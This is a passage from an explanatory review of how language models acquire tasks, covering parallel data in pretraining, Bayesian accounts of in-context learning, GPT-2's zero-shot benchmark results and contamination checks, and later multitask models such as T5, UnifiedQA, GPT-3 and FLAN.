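|---|---|---|---|---|
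| Briakou and colleagues | 1 billion | Translations replaced with other bilingual text | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| Briakou and colleagues | 8 billion | Translations replaced with other bilingual text | 30.4 | 27.4 |
| Shao and colleagues | 1.35 billion | All bilingual documents removed | 22.3 | 9.8 |
| Shao and colleagues | 1.35 billion | All bilingual documents removed except translations | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Qorib and colleagues | 1.1 billion | Translations moved away from their originals | 33.7 | 13.9 |

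All these scores come from prompts with five examples. The rows cannot be compared with one another because the languages and tests differ. Shao and colleagues average six translation directions, while the last row covers Indonesian into English.

The shuffling experiment is the most direct test of the idea behind WebText. Both models trained on the same Indonesian and English text, so the large difference in their scores must come from having a sentence and its translation together in the training data. Each model had only one training run, but the gap is much too large to be a likely accident. *OpenSeal* (2026), a study of models for Southeast Asian languages, reports a similar effect when training continues from an existing model. Replacing the Southeast Asian half of each translated pair with unrelated text lowered the score for translation into English from 38.0 to 23.2.

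Other skills depended much less on translations. When Shao and colleagues removed the bilingual documents, scores on inference and common-sense reasoning hardly changed. To find out why, they tested how often the nearest neighbour of a word or sentence inside the model was its translation. Halfway through the network, this rate fell only from 93.7 to 92.5 per cent for whole sentences, but from 68.7 to 55.1 per cent for single words. A rough sense of a sentence's meaning is apparently enough for inference, whereas translation requires the exact words. For example, the model trained without bilingual documents left out "immediately" when it translated "The students should receive a grant immediately" into German.

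Developers can also add translations to the training data on purpose. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026), models trained first on documents joined to their translations and then on ordinary text did better at both translation and general language understanding than models given the same amount of training on ordinary text alone. The order may matter, because when Qorib and colleagues put all the translated pairs at the start of training, the ability to translate disappeared once the pairs ran out.

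### The direction of the examples

A language model learns to predict what comes later from what came earlier, so the order within a demonstration matters too. Qorib and colleagues trained one model on ordinary text and then only on English sentences followed by their Indonesian translations. It scored 44.2 BLEU from English to Indonesian and 0.1 in the other direction, worse than the 1.5 of a model that had seen no translated pairs. Adding five examples to the prompt did not help. This narrow final training may have erased other abilities, so this is an extreme case. But it shows that a model can translate well in one direction without a general command of the two languages.

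In five of the six passages that Radford and colleagues print, the French comes before the English. GPT-2 was better at translating into English than into French, which they attributed to how much more English it had learned. Six passages are too few to show whether the order of the languages also contributed.

Summarisation should depend on order in the same way. Predicting a summary after "TL;DR:" gives a model practice in summarising, because the full text comes first. A headline comes before its article, so predicting from left to right instead gives practice in writing an article from a headline. None of these studies removed summaries from the training data to test this. Translations are easier to study because a program can find them by checking the language of each sentence, so the evidence that models learn tasks from demonstrations is stronger for translation.

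### How a prompt picks out a task

A model that has learned to translate must still recognise when a prompt calls for translation. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that it does this the same way it works out what kind of document it is reading. Biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that has recognised this pattern will continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

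They call the underlying pattern a concept. A model that predicts text perfectly has to weigh every concept by how well it fits the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∑ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts (an integral if they vary continuously). Suppose that 1 per cent of texts are lists of translations and the rest are ordinary prose, and that each translated pair in a prompt is 20 times as likely in such a list as in prose. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the text is a list of translations rises to 17 per cent after one pair, 80 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. The model's parameters do not change. The examples only make one continuation more likely than the others.

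Prompts are odd documents, though, since no biography goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept still wins as the number of examples grows, provided that for every other concept θ

∑ⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

θ* is the concept behind the prompt, and KLⱼ measures how much the two concepts differ in their predictions for the jth word of an example. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the unnatural joins between examples. Longer examples also help, because they make the left side larger.

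The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly, the same idealisation as in the shared-minimum argument. It also assumes that the prompt's concept occurs in that text. To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It did not rise when they trained a network on only one concept, or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. On this account, a prompt selects a task the model already knows rather than teaching a new one.

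The same experiments show that models with almost the same next-word loss can differ in task performance. On one version of the data, a 16-layer transformer (the type of network used in GPT-2) had a loss of 1.33 on unseen text, and an LSTM, an older type of network, had a loss of 1.35. With 64 examples in the prompt, the transformer got 85 per cent of answers right and the LSTM got 96 per cent.

Whether large language models work this way is disputed. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work showing that they violate the martingale property. Under this property, a learner's current prediction equals the average of the predictions it would make after seeing one more example, weighted by how likely it thinks each possible example is. A Bayesian learner always has this property when the order of the examples does not matter. But the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes work in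 which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor even for kinds of function they had not met in training, which Xie's networks could not do. Examples could still help a model identify a pattern it has learned from text even if the model does not follow Bayes' rule exactly.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, tested that broader idea on real text, using GPT-2 and a public copy of WebText. Few web pages contain lists of solved examples, but many repeat a pattern. One passage on infant deaths contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs automatically, the researchers trained a model for one step on the earlier phrase and checked whether this improved its prediction of the end of the later phrase. They then replaced the last word of each later phrase with a random one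 and continued training GPT-2 on the altered text.

The models became much worse at learning from examples in a prompt. Across nine simple tasks, such as changing "fly" to "flew" or copying a list of words, accuracy above chance fell by an average of 51 per cent. Damaging the same number of randomly chosen words lowered it by 2 per cent. But when the models were fine-tuned on 128 examples of each task, the choice of damaged words made almost no difference. The largest model averaged 62.4 per cent after losing the parallel phrases and 62.1 per cent after losing random words. The models could still do the tasks, but they had become worse at inferring from a prompt which task to do.

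Replacing the expected words with random ones teaches a model not to rely on patterns, so the drop is probably larger than it would be if the patterns were merely absent. The effect was also smaller in larger models, at 52 per cent for the model with 345 million parameters and 38 per cent for the largest. None of the nine tasks was translation or summarisation.

PaLM, too, could do a task without always recognising it from the prompt. Briakou and colleagues found that translations in its training data often follow a label such as "French:", the prompt researchers usually use, or "Français:", the language's own name for itself. When they asked PaLM to translate from English without examples, the usual label produced text in the right language only 69 per cent of the time. Using the language's own name raised this to 97 per cent, and the average translation score rose from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF,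 a measure like BLEU that compares sequences of letters. The English label was more common in the training data, so frequency doesn't explain the gain. More likely, a word in the target language raises the chance that the text will continue in that language. With five examples in the prompt, both labels scored 50.3.

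## How well did GPT-2 do tasks it had not been trained on?

GPT-2 set records for predicting text, but it did badly on most tasks that required it to write a response, such as a summary or an answer. Its summaries scored about the same as three sentences picked at random from the article, and it answered 4 per cent of factual questions correctly. Radford and colleagues called all these tests "zero-shot", meaning they did not change the model's parameters for any of them, though some of the prompts contained solved examples.

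### Four sizes of one model

The team trained four transformers on WebText, with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. (OpenAI later reported the first three sizes as 124, 355 and 774 million.) The smallest has 12 layers and matches OpenAI's earlier model, GPT. The second has 24 layers and is as large as the largest version of BERT, a Google model from 2018. The largest has 48 layers and is called GPT-2.

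A language model outputs only probabilities, and researchers can get an answer from these in two ways. If the test offers a list of candidates, they compute the probability of the text with each candidate filled in and choose the one that gives the highest probability. If the answer is free text, they generate it one token at a time, either by always taking the most probable next token (greedy decoding) or by picking at random among the k most probable ones (top-k sampling).

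### Predicting text from other sources

The first tests used the task GPT-2 had trained on, next-word prediction, but with text from elsewhere. The usual measure is perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) ∑ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of words. Suppose a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better. Two of the datasets, enwik8 and text8, use bits per character instead, the average of −log₂ p over characters (or bytes, for enwik8).

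| Test | Measure | 117M | 345M | 762M | 1,542M | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Perplexity | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 | 99.8 |
| LAMBADA | Accuracy | 45.99 | 55.48 | 60.12 | 63.24 | 59.23 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Accuracy | 87.65 | 92.35 | 93.45 | 93.30 | 85.7 |
| Children's Book Test, names | Accuracy | 83.4 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 89.05 | 82.3 |
| WikiText-2 | Perplexity | 29.41 | 22.76 | 19.93 | 18.34 | 39.14 |
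| Penn Treebank | Perplexity | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 | 46.54 |
| enwik8 | Bits per byte | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| text8 | Bits per character | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 | 18.3 |
| One Billion Word | Perplexity | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 | 21.8 |

GPT-2 beat the record on seven of the eight datasets, counting the two parts of the Children's Book Test as one. Its margin was large on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, which have only one to two million words of training data for other models. On One Billion Word, its perplexity was almost twice the record. That dataset is the largest of the eight, which helps models trained on it. Its makers also shuffled the sentences, which removes the long-range structure that GPT-2 could otherwise use.

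Many of these datasets contain traces of earlier processing, such as punctuation split off from words. Radford and colleagues wrote reversible rules to undo this, which improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. That gain is larger than GPT-2's lead on WikiText-103 over the previous record holder, Transformer-XL, which was trained on that dataset.

The seven records are impressive because most of the competing models had trained on the dataset in question. But they are not evidence of seven skills, since most of the tests involve the same task, predicting text, applied to different sources. The paper calls this "domain transfer" to distinguish it from the transfer between tasks that it tests later.

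### Choosing the last word, and resolving a pronoun

Two of the tests come closer to separate tasks. In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, and the test's makers chose passages in which people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess that word. GPT-2 got 52.66 per cent right, compared with 19 per cent for earlier language models. Most of its wrong answers were plausible next words that could not end the sentence. The team therefore added a filter to rule out stop words (very common words such as "the" or "and"), which raised accuracy to 63.24 per cent.

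OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, lists only the higher figure as the record. Without the filter, GPT-2 would have been 6.6 points below the previous best of 59.23. The filter does not change the model's parameters, but it supplies a fact about the task that GPT-2 had not inferred from the passages. The system that set the earlier record also had outside help, because it could choose only words that appear in the passage. The same restriction would have lowered GPT-2's score, since 19 per cent of the answers do not appear there. People score above 95 per cent on this task.

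Like decaNLP's pronoun puzzles, the Winograd Schema Challenge consists of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. The researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate and took the version to which GPT-2 gave the higher probability. This was correct in 70.70 per cent of cases. The previous record was 63.7, and people score above 92. The test has only 273 items, so GPT-2's lead is 19 items, and the standard error of its score is 2.8 points. GPT-2 clearly did better than guessing, which MQAN never did on decaNLP's pronoun questions, but its lead over the previous record is less certain. Radford and colleagues referred readers to a critique of the test for context.

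### Tasks with an answer to write

| Task and dataset | Prompt | How the model wrote the answer | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (CoQA) | A passage, the conversation about it so far, then "A:" | Greedy decoding | 55 F1 | People: 89 |
| Summarisation (CNN and Daily Mail) | An article, then "TL;DR:" | 100 tokens by top-k sampling with k = 2; the first three sentences count as the summary | 21.40 average ROUGE | Best system: 32.75 |
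| Translation, English to French (WMT-14) | Pairs of sentences joined by an equals sign, then a new sentence and an equals sign | Greedy decoding; the first sentence counts | 5 BLEU | Slightly below word-for-word substitution |
| Translation, French to English (WMT-14) | Example pairs, then a new sentence | Greedy decoding; the first sentence counts | 11.5 BLEU | Best unsupervised system: 33.5 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | Example questions with answers, then a new question | Not specified | 4.1 per cent exact match | Systems that search for documents: 30 to 50 per cent |

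Of these tasks, GPT-2 did best on CoQA, a set of conversations in which one person asks another about a passage. It equalled or beat three of the four baseline systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. A system built on BERT was already close to the human score of 89.

Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 often used simple rules of thumb, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. One of their printed examples has a passage about the 2008 Olympic torch relay, which included an ascent of Mount Everest. Asked whether the relay climbed any mountains, GPT-2 answered "Everest", where most people had answered "yes". Another passage is about a secretary who lives in Sweden. Asked where she lives, GPT-2 answered "Stockholm", which fits someone living in Sweden but is not in the passage. Both answers suit the topic but do not answer the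 question correctly. From the second question onwards, CoQA prompts also include earlier questions with human answers, which help GPT-2 with the form of its answer.

### What "TL;DR:" showed

To test whether the cue made a difference, the team also generated summaries without it.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained system | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 32.75 |
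| First three sentences of the article | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 | 31.55 |
| Older neural network, trained on the task | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 | 23.99 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the cue | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 | 15.03 |

The model, articles and decoding were the same with and without "TL;DR:", so the cue must have caused the 6.4-point difference. Although nobody had trained GPT-2 to summarise, it had evidently learned that the text after this cue is related to the text before it. This is good evidence that a few characters of ordinary text can prompt a model to attempt a task.

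This result is poor evidence that GPT-2 could summarize. A summary has to select what matters, yet GPT-2 scored only 0.4 points higher on average than three sentences picked at random, and it scored lower on ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of words. The cue may have helped mainly by keeping the model on the article's subject when it would otherwise have continued with new material. Any text that stays close to the article's wording will share some words with the reference summary. A cue that invited a comment on the article without asking for a summary could have tested this, but the paper reports no such control.

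ROUGE may be somewhat unfair to GPT-2, because it gives no credit for paraphrase and the random sentences are taken directly from the article. But the summaries also had faults that ROUGE does not measure. They confused details such as the number of cars in a crash, and they often focused on the end of the article. For a report about a family that fled the bombing in Yemen, GPT-2 wrote three accurate sentences about the war and left out the family. It also repeated itself, writing that a submarine for rich holidaymakers "can be used for diving, snorkelling and even snorkel diving."

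### Translation and factual questions

The translations show a model with good English and very little French. GPT-2 had no French pages in its training data, but it translated French into English better than several systems built to learn translation from unpaired text. One French test sentence is about a man whose free hernia operation would let him work again. In GPT-2's version, the man has been promised an "operation gratuity" that "would not allow him to travel". The model seems to have matched "gratuite" ("free") and "travailler" ("to work") to the English words they resemble, then built a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. When GPT-2 translated the same story into French, its fluent English was no help, and the output broke down into a repeated phrase, "j'ai réussi, j'ai réussi" ("I succeeded, I succeeded").

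Natural Questions consists of factual questions, which GPT-2 had to answer from its parameters alone. A program that always gives the most common answer for each type of question, such as "who" or "where", gets 1.0 per cent right. The smallest of the four models did no better, while GPT-2 got 4.1 per cent right, 5.3 times the smallest model's score. A footnote to the paper reports that Alec Radford, its first author, answered 14 out of 100 questions correctly under the same conditions, though he credited himself with 17.

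GPT-2's probabilities were a useful guide to which of its answers were right, despite its low average score. On the 1 per cent of questions where it was most confident, it was right 63.1 per cent of the time, and this group contained about 15 per cent of all its correct answers. Radford and colleagues call the model well calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers it gives a 60 per cent probability are right about 60 per cent of the time. Their list of its 30 most confident answers roughly supports this, with an average probability of 59 per cent and 22 correct answers (73 per cent). Some of the errors resemble those on CoQA. GPT-2 named Janet Yellen when asked who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve, a post she had held herself, and answered Montana when asked which state is on Montana's western border.

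### Which of these tests were zero-shot

The prompts for translation and factual questions both included solved examples, which showed GPT-2 the task and the kind of answer expected. Researchers would now call these tests few-shot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, called the term "zero-shot transfer" potentially ambiguous, because a model whose parameters stay fixed may still receive demonstrations. It kept "zero-shot" for prompts with an instruction and no examples. By that definition, summarisation is the GPT-2 paper's clearest zero-shot test among the tasks that required a written answer, and GPT-2's summaries barely matched randomly chosen sentences.

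Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on versions of only four of decaNLP's ten tasks (question answering, translation, summarisation and pronoun resolution). Only the summarisation dataset was the same, and MQAN had scored about 24 on it. They did not test inference, sentiment, semantic roles, relation extraction, dialogue or database queries. Inference would have been especially informative, because a model can't do it by finding a likely name in the text. They planned to fine-tune GPT-2 on decaNLP later.

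### Did scores rise steadily with size?

The paper's abstract states that a larger model "improves performance in a log-linear fashion across tasks", which means that each doubling of the number of parameters adds the same number of points to the score. *A Survey on Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2020) repeats the claim without qualification.

This can be checked against the published scores. The four models are not exactly a factor of two apart in size, so the table below divides each gain by the number of doublings between one model and the next. For perplexity, a constant percentage reduction is equivalent to a constant gain.

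| Test | Improvement per doubling | 117M to 345M | 345M to 762M | 762M to 1,542M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Points of accuracy | 6.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Points of accuracy | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Children's Book Test, names | Points of accuracy | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Penn Treebank | Cut in perplexity | 19% | 13% | 11% |
| WikiText-2 | Cut in perplexity | 15% | 11% | 8% |
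| WikiText-103 | Cut in perplexity | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| One Billion Word | Cut in perplexity | 17% | 18% | 5% |

Larger models almost always did better. Across the ten measures reported for all four sizes, 29 of the 30 steps up in size brought an improvement, and the exception was a drop of 0.15 points on common nouns in the Children's Book Test. But on every measure except WikiText-103, the last step brought a smaller gain per doubling of model size than the first. Part of this was unavoidable on the Children's Book Test, where people score 96 per cent on common nouns and 92 per cent on names, so GPT-2 had little room left to improve. On LAMBADA it had plenty of room, but the gain per doubling still halved.

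For reading comprehension, summarisation, translation and factual questions, the paper plots curves but gives few numbers. Radford and colleagues note in the discussion that language models begin to beat trivial baselines on question answering and translation only once they are large enough. This looks more like a late start than a straight-line improvement with size. Elsewhere they call their results "much noisier across tasks" than those of earlier work on model size. Results from four models, each trained once, support the claim that larger models do better, but not a particular formula relating size to performance.

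### Had GPT-2 seen the tests?

WebText, the millions of web pages GPT-2 was trained on, may have contained some of the test items. To check, the team converted WebText to lowercase, removed punctuation, and stored every sequence of eight words (an 8-gram) in Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set. It never reports a member as missing, but it occasionally reports an item as present when it isn't, here with a probability of at most one in 100 million. The team then counted how many of each test set's 8-grams were in the filters.

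The test sets of six language-modelling datasets overlapped with WebText by 0.9 to 6.3 per cent, with an average of 3.2. They overlapped more with their own training sets, by 5.9 per cent on average and 13.2 per cent for One Billion Word, though the WikiText-2 and text8 test sets overlapped more with WebText. Models trained on those datasets, including the earlier record holders, therefore had a similar advantage. Eric Zelikman, in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), wrote that 2 to 9 per cent of the WikiText data overlapped with OpenAI's, but the 9 is the overlap between WikiText-103's test set and its own training set.

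Where the team measured the effect on scores, it was small:

- About 15 per cent of the news passages in CoQA were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 F1 points higher on those. This raised its total by 0.5 to 1 point. The questions and answers themselves could not have been in WebText, because CoQA came out after the last pages were collected.
- Leaving out every LAMBADA passage with any overlap changed the perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7 and the accuracy from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent.
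- Ten Winograd schemas shared an 8-gram with WebText. Two of those were false alarms, and only one of the others appeared in a context that gave away the answer.
- *The Jungle Book*, one of the test books in the Children's Book Test, was in WebText, so the team reported scores on the validation books instead.

OpenAI's researchers also checked whether GPT-2 copies its training text, WebText. It can recite passages that occur there many times, such as the Gettysburg Address, which appears about 40 times. But when it continued unseen articles, most of its samples had less than 1 per cent overlap with WebText, while the real continuations had a median of 2.6 per cent. Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University and a former OpenAI intern, called this "fairly convincing evidence" of generalisation in his commentary *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). The low overlap is evidence against long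 verbatim copying, but GPT-2 may still have been reusing patterns and facts in slightly different words.

An 8-gram filter has the same limitation. It misses a copied passage if one word in every eight has been changed, and it usually misses paraphrases and translations. One of the questions GPT-2 answered with confidence was "What is the meaning of shalom in english?", which is eight words long. The filter would catch a page containing that question, but not one that explains that shalom means peace. Such near matches can affect accuracy. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) used a search engine's scoring formula to find training sentences similar to each test item. The two models it examined were 3 to 10 per cent more accurate on items with some match. Similar sentences seemed to help more than exact copies, which is plausible because a copy of a puzzle repeats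 the ambiguous pronoun without giving the solution.

The filter also cannot detect training text that gave GPT-2 practice at a task, such as other French sentences with their translations. This is hardly a flaw in the experiment, since Radford and colleagues built WebText to include such practice. But low overlap shows only that GPT-2 had not memorised the answers, not that the tasks were new to it.

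### What researchers made of it

Radford and colleagues described GPT-2's summaries as "still only rudimentary" by quantitative measures and wrote that, for practical purposes, its zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able". They added that it must be no better than random on many practical tasks. A year later, Brown and colleagues cited GPT-2's scores on CoQA and Natural Questions as examples of results "far inferior to fine-tuning".

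Most of the public argument in February 2019 was about OpenAI's decision to withhold the largest model for fear of misuse. The model's sample texts, above all a news story about English-speaking unicorns, drew far more attention than its BLEU scores. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that academic NLP researchers reacted largely negatively, and that many called the model nothing special. He agreed that it involved no real algorithmic leap but thought this criticism missed the point, because showing that something is possible is often the hardest step. Lowe also saw no algorithmic contribution but still thought it was important to learn how strong a scaled-up model could be.

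In a blog post, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton called the results "interesting but not surprising" and a step in the direction the whole field was already heading. But he also wrote that GPT-2 often outperformed previous approaches on zero-shot tasks. It did so on the language-modelling tests and the Winograd schemas, but the best systems for reading comprehension, summarisation, translation and factual questions were far ahead of it.

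On the day GPT-2 was announced, Socher, one of the creators of decaNLP, told MIT Technology Review that it was a good example of a more general-purpose language learning system. "I think these ..." he said.

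## How did the two ideas lead to models that follow instructions?

MQAN could do ten tasks, but it had to learn almost all its English from their labelled examples. GPT-2 had learned far more English from web pages, but a prompt often failed to make it do the task. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers combined the two methods by training models first on web text, as Radford and colleagues had done, and then on labelled examples of many tasks stated in words, as McCann and colleagues had done.

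### T5 and the text prefix

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2020), Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues named both decaNLP and GPT-2 as inspirations for T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion parameters. Every T5 task takes text as input and returns text as output, and a short prefix marks the task. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the model should write "Das ist gut." For natural language inference, the input is "mnli premise: I hate pigeons. hypothesis: My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity." and the correct output is "entailment". T5 has neither a classifier nor MQAN's pointers, so it generates every answer from its vocabulary, even when the answer is a label or a phrase from the passage.

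T5 kept decaNLP's single format but dropped its plain-English questions. For example, it labeled one task "mnli", which is the name of a dataset and doesn't describe the task.

To pretrain T5, the team collected about 750 GB of web text, almost 20 times as much as GPT-2 had. They kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99 per cent likely to be English, so T5 had to learn German, French and Romanian almost entirely from labelled translations. They then deleted short stretches of the text and trained the model to write the missing words.

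In this format, multitask learning means pouring all the datasets into one pool, and the remaining decision is how often to draw from each. Raffel and colleagues drew from dataset m with probability

rₘ = min(eₘ, K) / ∑ min(eₙ, K),

where eₘ is its number of examples and K is a limit. Suppose three datasets have 1,000,000, 100,000 and 10,000 examples. Without a limit, 90 per cent of the training would go to the largest and 1 per cent to the smallest. With K = 100,000, the shares are 48, 48 and 5 per cent.

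McCann and colleagues had given every task an equal share. In the T5 experiments, equal shares gave the worst results on most tasks. The score on SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language-understanding tasks, was 63.4 with equal shares and between 65.1 and 70.0 with the various limits. Raffel and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised the small datasets, or had trained too little on the large ones or on unlabelled text.

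### Multitask training against fine-tuning

They then compared five ways to use the same tasks, all with a model of 220 million parameters.

| Training | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | Summarisation | English to German | English to French | English to Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then fine-tuning on one task | 83.3 | 71.4 | 80.9 | 19.2 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 27.7 |
| Web text and all tasks mixed, no fine-tuning | 81.4 | 67.3 | 79.8 | 19.2 | 25.2 | 36.3 | 27.8 |
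| Web text and all tasks mixed, then fine-tuning on one task | 83.1 | 71.0 | 80.3 | 19.1 | 27.1 | 39.8 | 28.1 |
| The same, but without the target task in the mixture | 82.0 | 71.7 | 80.0 | 19.1 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 27.9 |
| All tasks mixed without web text, then fine-tuning on one task | 79.9 | 65.4 | 77.4 | 19.0 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 28.0 |

Mixing everything without fine-tuning lowered five of the seven scores, with the largest losses on SuperGLUE (4.1 points) and French (3.5). MQAN had shown the same pattern. The comparison even favoured the mixed model, because Raffel and colleagues let themselves pick the best moment in its training separately for each task. A single set of parameters would have scored no higher and probably lower. (The fine-tuned models were not pure specialists either, since the team treated all of GLUE as one task, and all of SuperGLUE as another.)

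Fine-tuning on the target task afterwards closed nearly the whole gap. This held even when the mixture had left that task out, which Raffel and colleagues took as a sign that a model trained on a variety of tasks can still adapt to new ones. But the model did no better than one trained only on web text before fine-tuning, so training on the other tasks had made little difference.

The model in the last row was trained most like decaNLP's, because it learned only from labelled tasks before fine-tuning. It scored 6.0 points lower on SuperGLUE and 3.5 lower on SQuAD than the model that began with web text, while the translation scores hardly changed. This fits the explanation that web text mainly taught the model English, which helps least when the output is in another language.

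Model size made a larger difference than any of these schedules. When Raffel and colleagues quadrupled the parameters and kept the number of training steps the same, the fine-tuned SuperGLUE score rose from 71.4 to 78.0.

### UnifiedQA: one model for four kinds of question

The tasks in the T5 mixture had little in common. Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020), in *UNIFIEDQA*, thought joint training would work better with a narrower choice, and they trained T5 only on question answering. Researchers had been building separate models for four formats:

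- extractive questions, whose answer is a phrase in a passage;
- abstractive questions, which the model must answer in its own words;
- multiple-choice questions;
- yes-or-no questions.

Khashabi and colleagues believed that all four formats require much the same reasoning. They trained the model on eight datasets with no prefix to identify the format, so it had to infer the format from the question. For example, given "What does photosynthesis produce that helps plants grow? (A) water (B) oxygen (C) protein (D) sugar", the model should output "sugar".

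The resulting 11-billion-parameter model did about as well as eight T5 models of the same size, each trained on one dataset, and slightly better on average. Its training drew equally from every dataset, the policy that had worked worst for T5, so equal mixing seems to do less harm when the tasks are similar. This supports Gardner and colleagues' view that transfer is likely only between tasks that resemble each other.

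Khashabi and colleagues also tested the model on 12 datasets it had not trained on. It averaged 60.7, while models trained on a single format averaged between 24.2 and 45.8. Most of that lead comes from the single-format models doing badly on formats they had not trained on. For example, the multiple-choice model scored 2.6 on one set of yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score about 50, so it was evidently not answering "yes" or "no".

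A fairer comparison uses only the single-format model that matches each dataset, and those models' scores average 59.2. The unified model beat the matching model on 10 of the 12 datasets, but usually by only a point or two. Its lead was larger, at 24 and 16 points, on two datasets that require applying a passage to a new situation. On one yes-or-no dataset, the unified model scored 59.9 and the matching model scored 91.7.

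Removing one dataset at a time from training gave a similar result. Removing BoolQ, the only yes-or-no dataset of the eight, cut the model's BoolQ score from 90.2 to 8.3 but changed no other score by more than a point. Removing SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, cut the score on that dataset from 89.6 to 47.3 and again hardly changed the others. The model needed training on each kind of answer, and training on one format did little to improve its scores on another.

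The unified model was more useful as a starting point for further training. Fine-tuning it on a hard science exam with about 1,000 training questions gave 75.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.4 per cent for fine-tuning plain T5. Part of that gain may have come from the model's earlier training, since the exam was among the eight datasets it had already seen. On larger datasets that were new to the model, the gain was 1.5 percentage points or less.

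### GPT-3: examples in the prompt

OpenAI continued with next-word prediction alone. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and never changed those parameters for a particular task. Each prompt had an instruction and either no solved examples (zero-shot), one (one-shot) or several (few-shot). The researchers chose these terms to leave open whether a model learns a task from its prompt or "simply recognizes patterns seen during training".

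Examples helped GPT-3 a great deal with translation and factual questions. According to figures collected in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), GPT-3 scored 21.2 BLEU from French to English without examples and 39.2 with them. GPT-2 had scored 11.5 with examples, and a dedicated system had scored 35.0. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 answered 14.6 per cent correctly without examples and 29.9 per cent with them, compared with 4.1 per cent for GPT-2.

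GPT-3 did much worse on inference. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) is a dataset of items that people wrote, in three rounds, to fool existing models. Guessing among its three labels gets about 33 per cent. GPT-3 scored 34.6, 35.4 and 34.5 per cent on the three rounds without examples, and 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 per cent with them. Radford and colleagues had not tested GPT-2 on inference, so these results were an early sign that next-word prediction does not teach all language tasks equally well.

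Wei and colleagues, following Brown's team, suggested that the format was part of the problem. People often write a sentence followed by its translation, but they rarely write a premise, a hypothesis, and then a verdict on whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. This makes an inference item awkward to continue as text. The same item can be written as an ordinary English question: "Does 'A woman is selling bread at the market' mean that 'Someone is selling food'?"

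### FLAN: holding out whole kinds of task

Wei and colleagues at Google started with a 137-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. They fine-tuned it on many tasks written as instructions, then tested it on types of tasks left out of the fine-tuning. They called the method instruction tuning and the resulting model FLAN.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" used 62 existing datasets, with ten templates written for each. One template for inference has the model read a text and determine whether the hypothesis "can be inferred from the premise". Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the possible answers were listed at the end, because a model that may write anything can split its probability among many ways of saying "yes".

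Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment and inference, and counted a task as new only if the model had not been fine-tuned on any dataset in its cluster. Training on one inference dataset and testing on another would have measured little more than a change of source. To test inference, they fine-tuned a model on the other clusters, leaving out paraphrase too because it is so close to inference. To test translation, they started again from the original model and left out translation.

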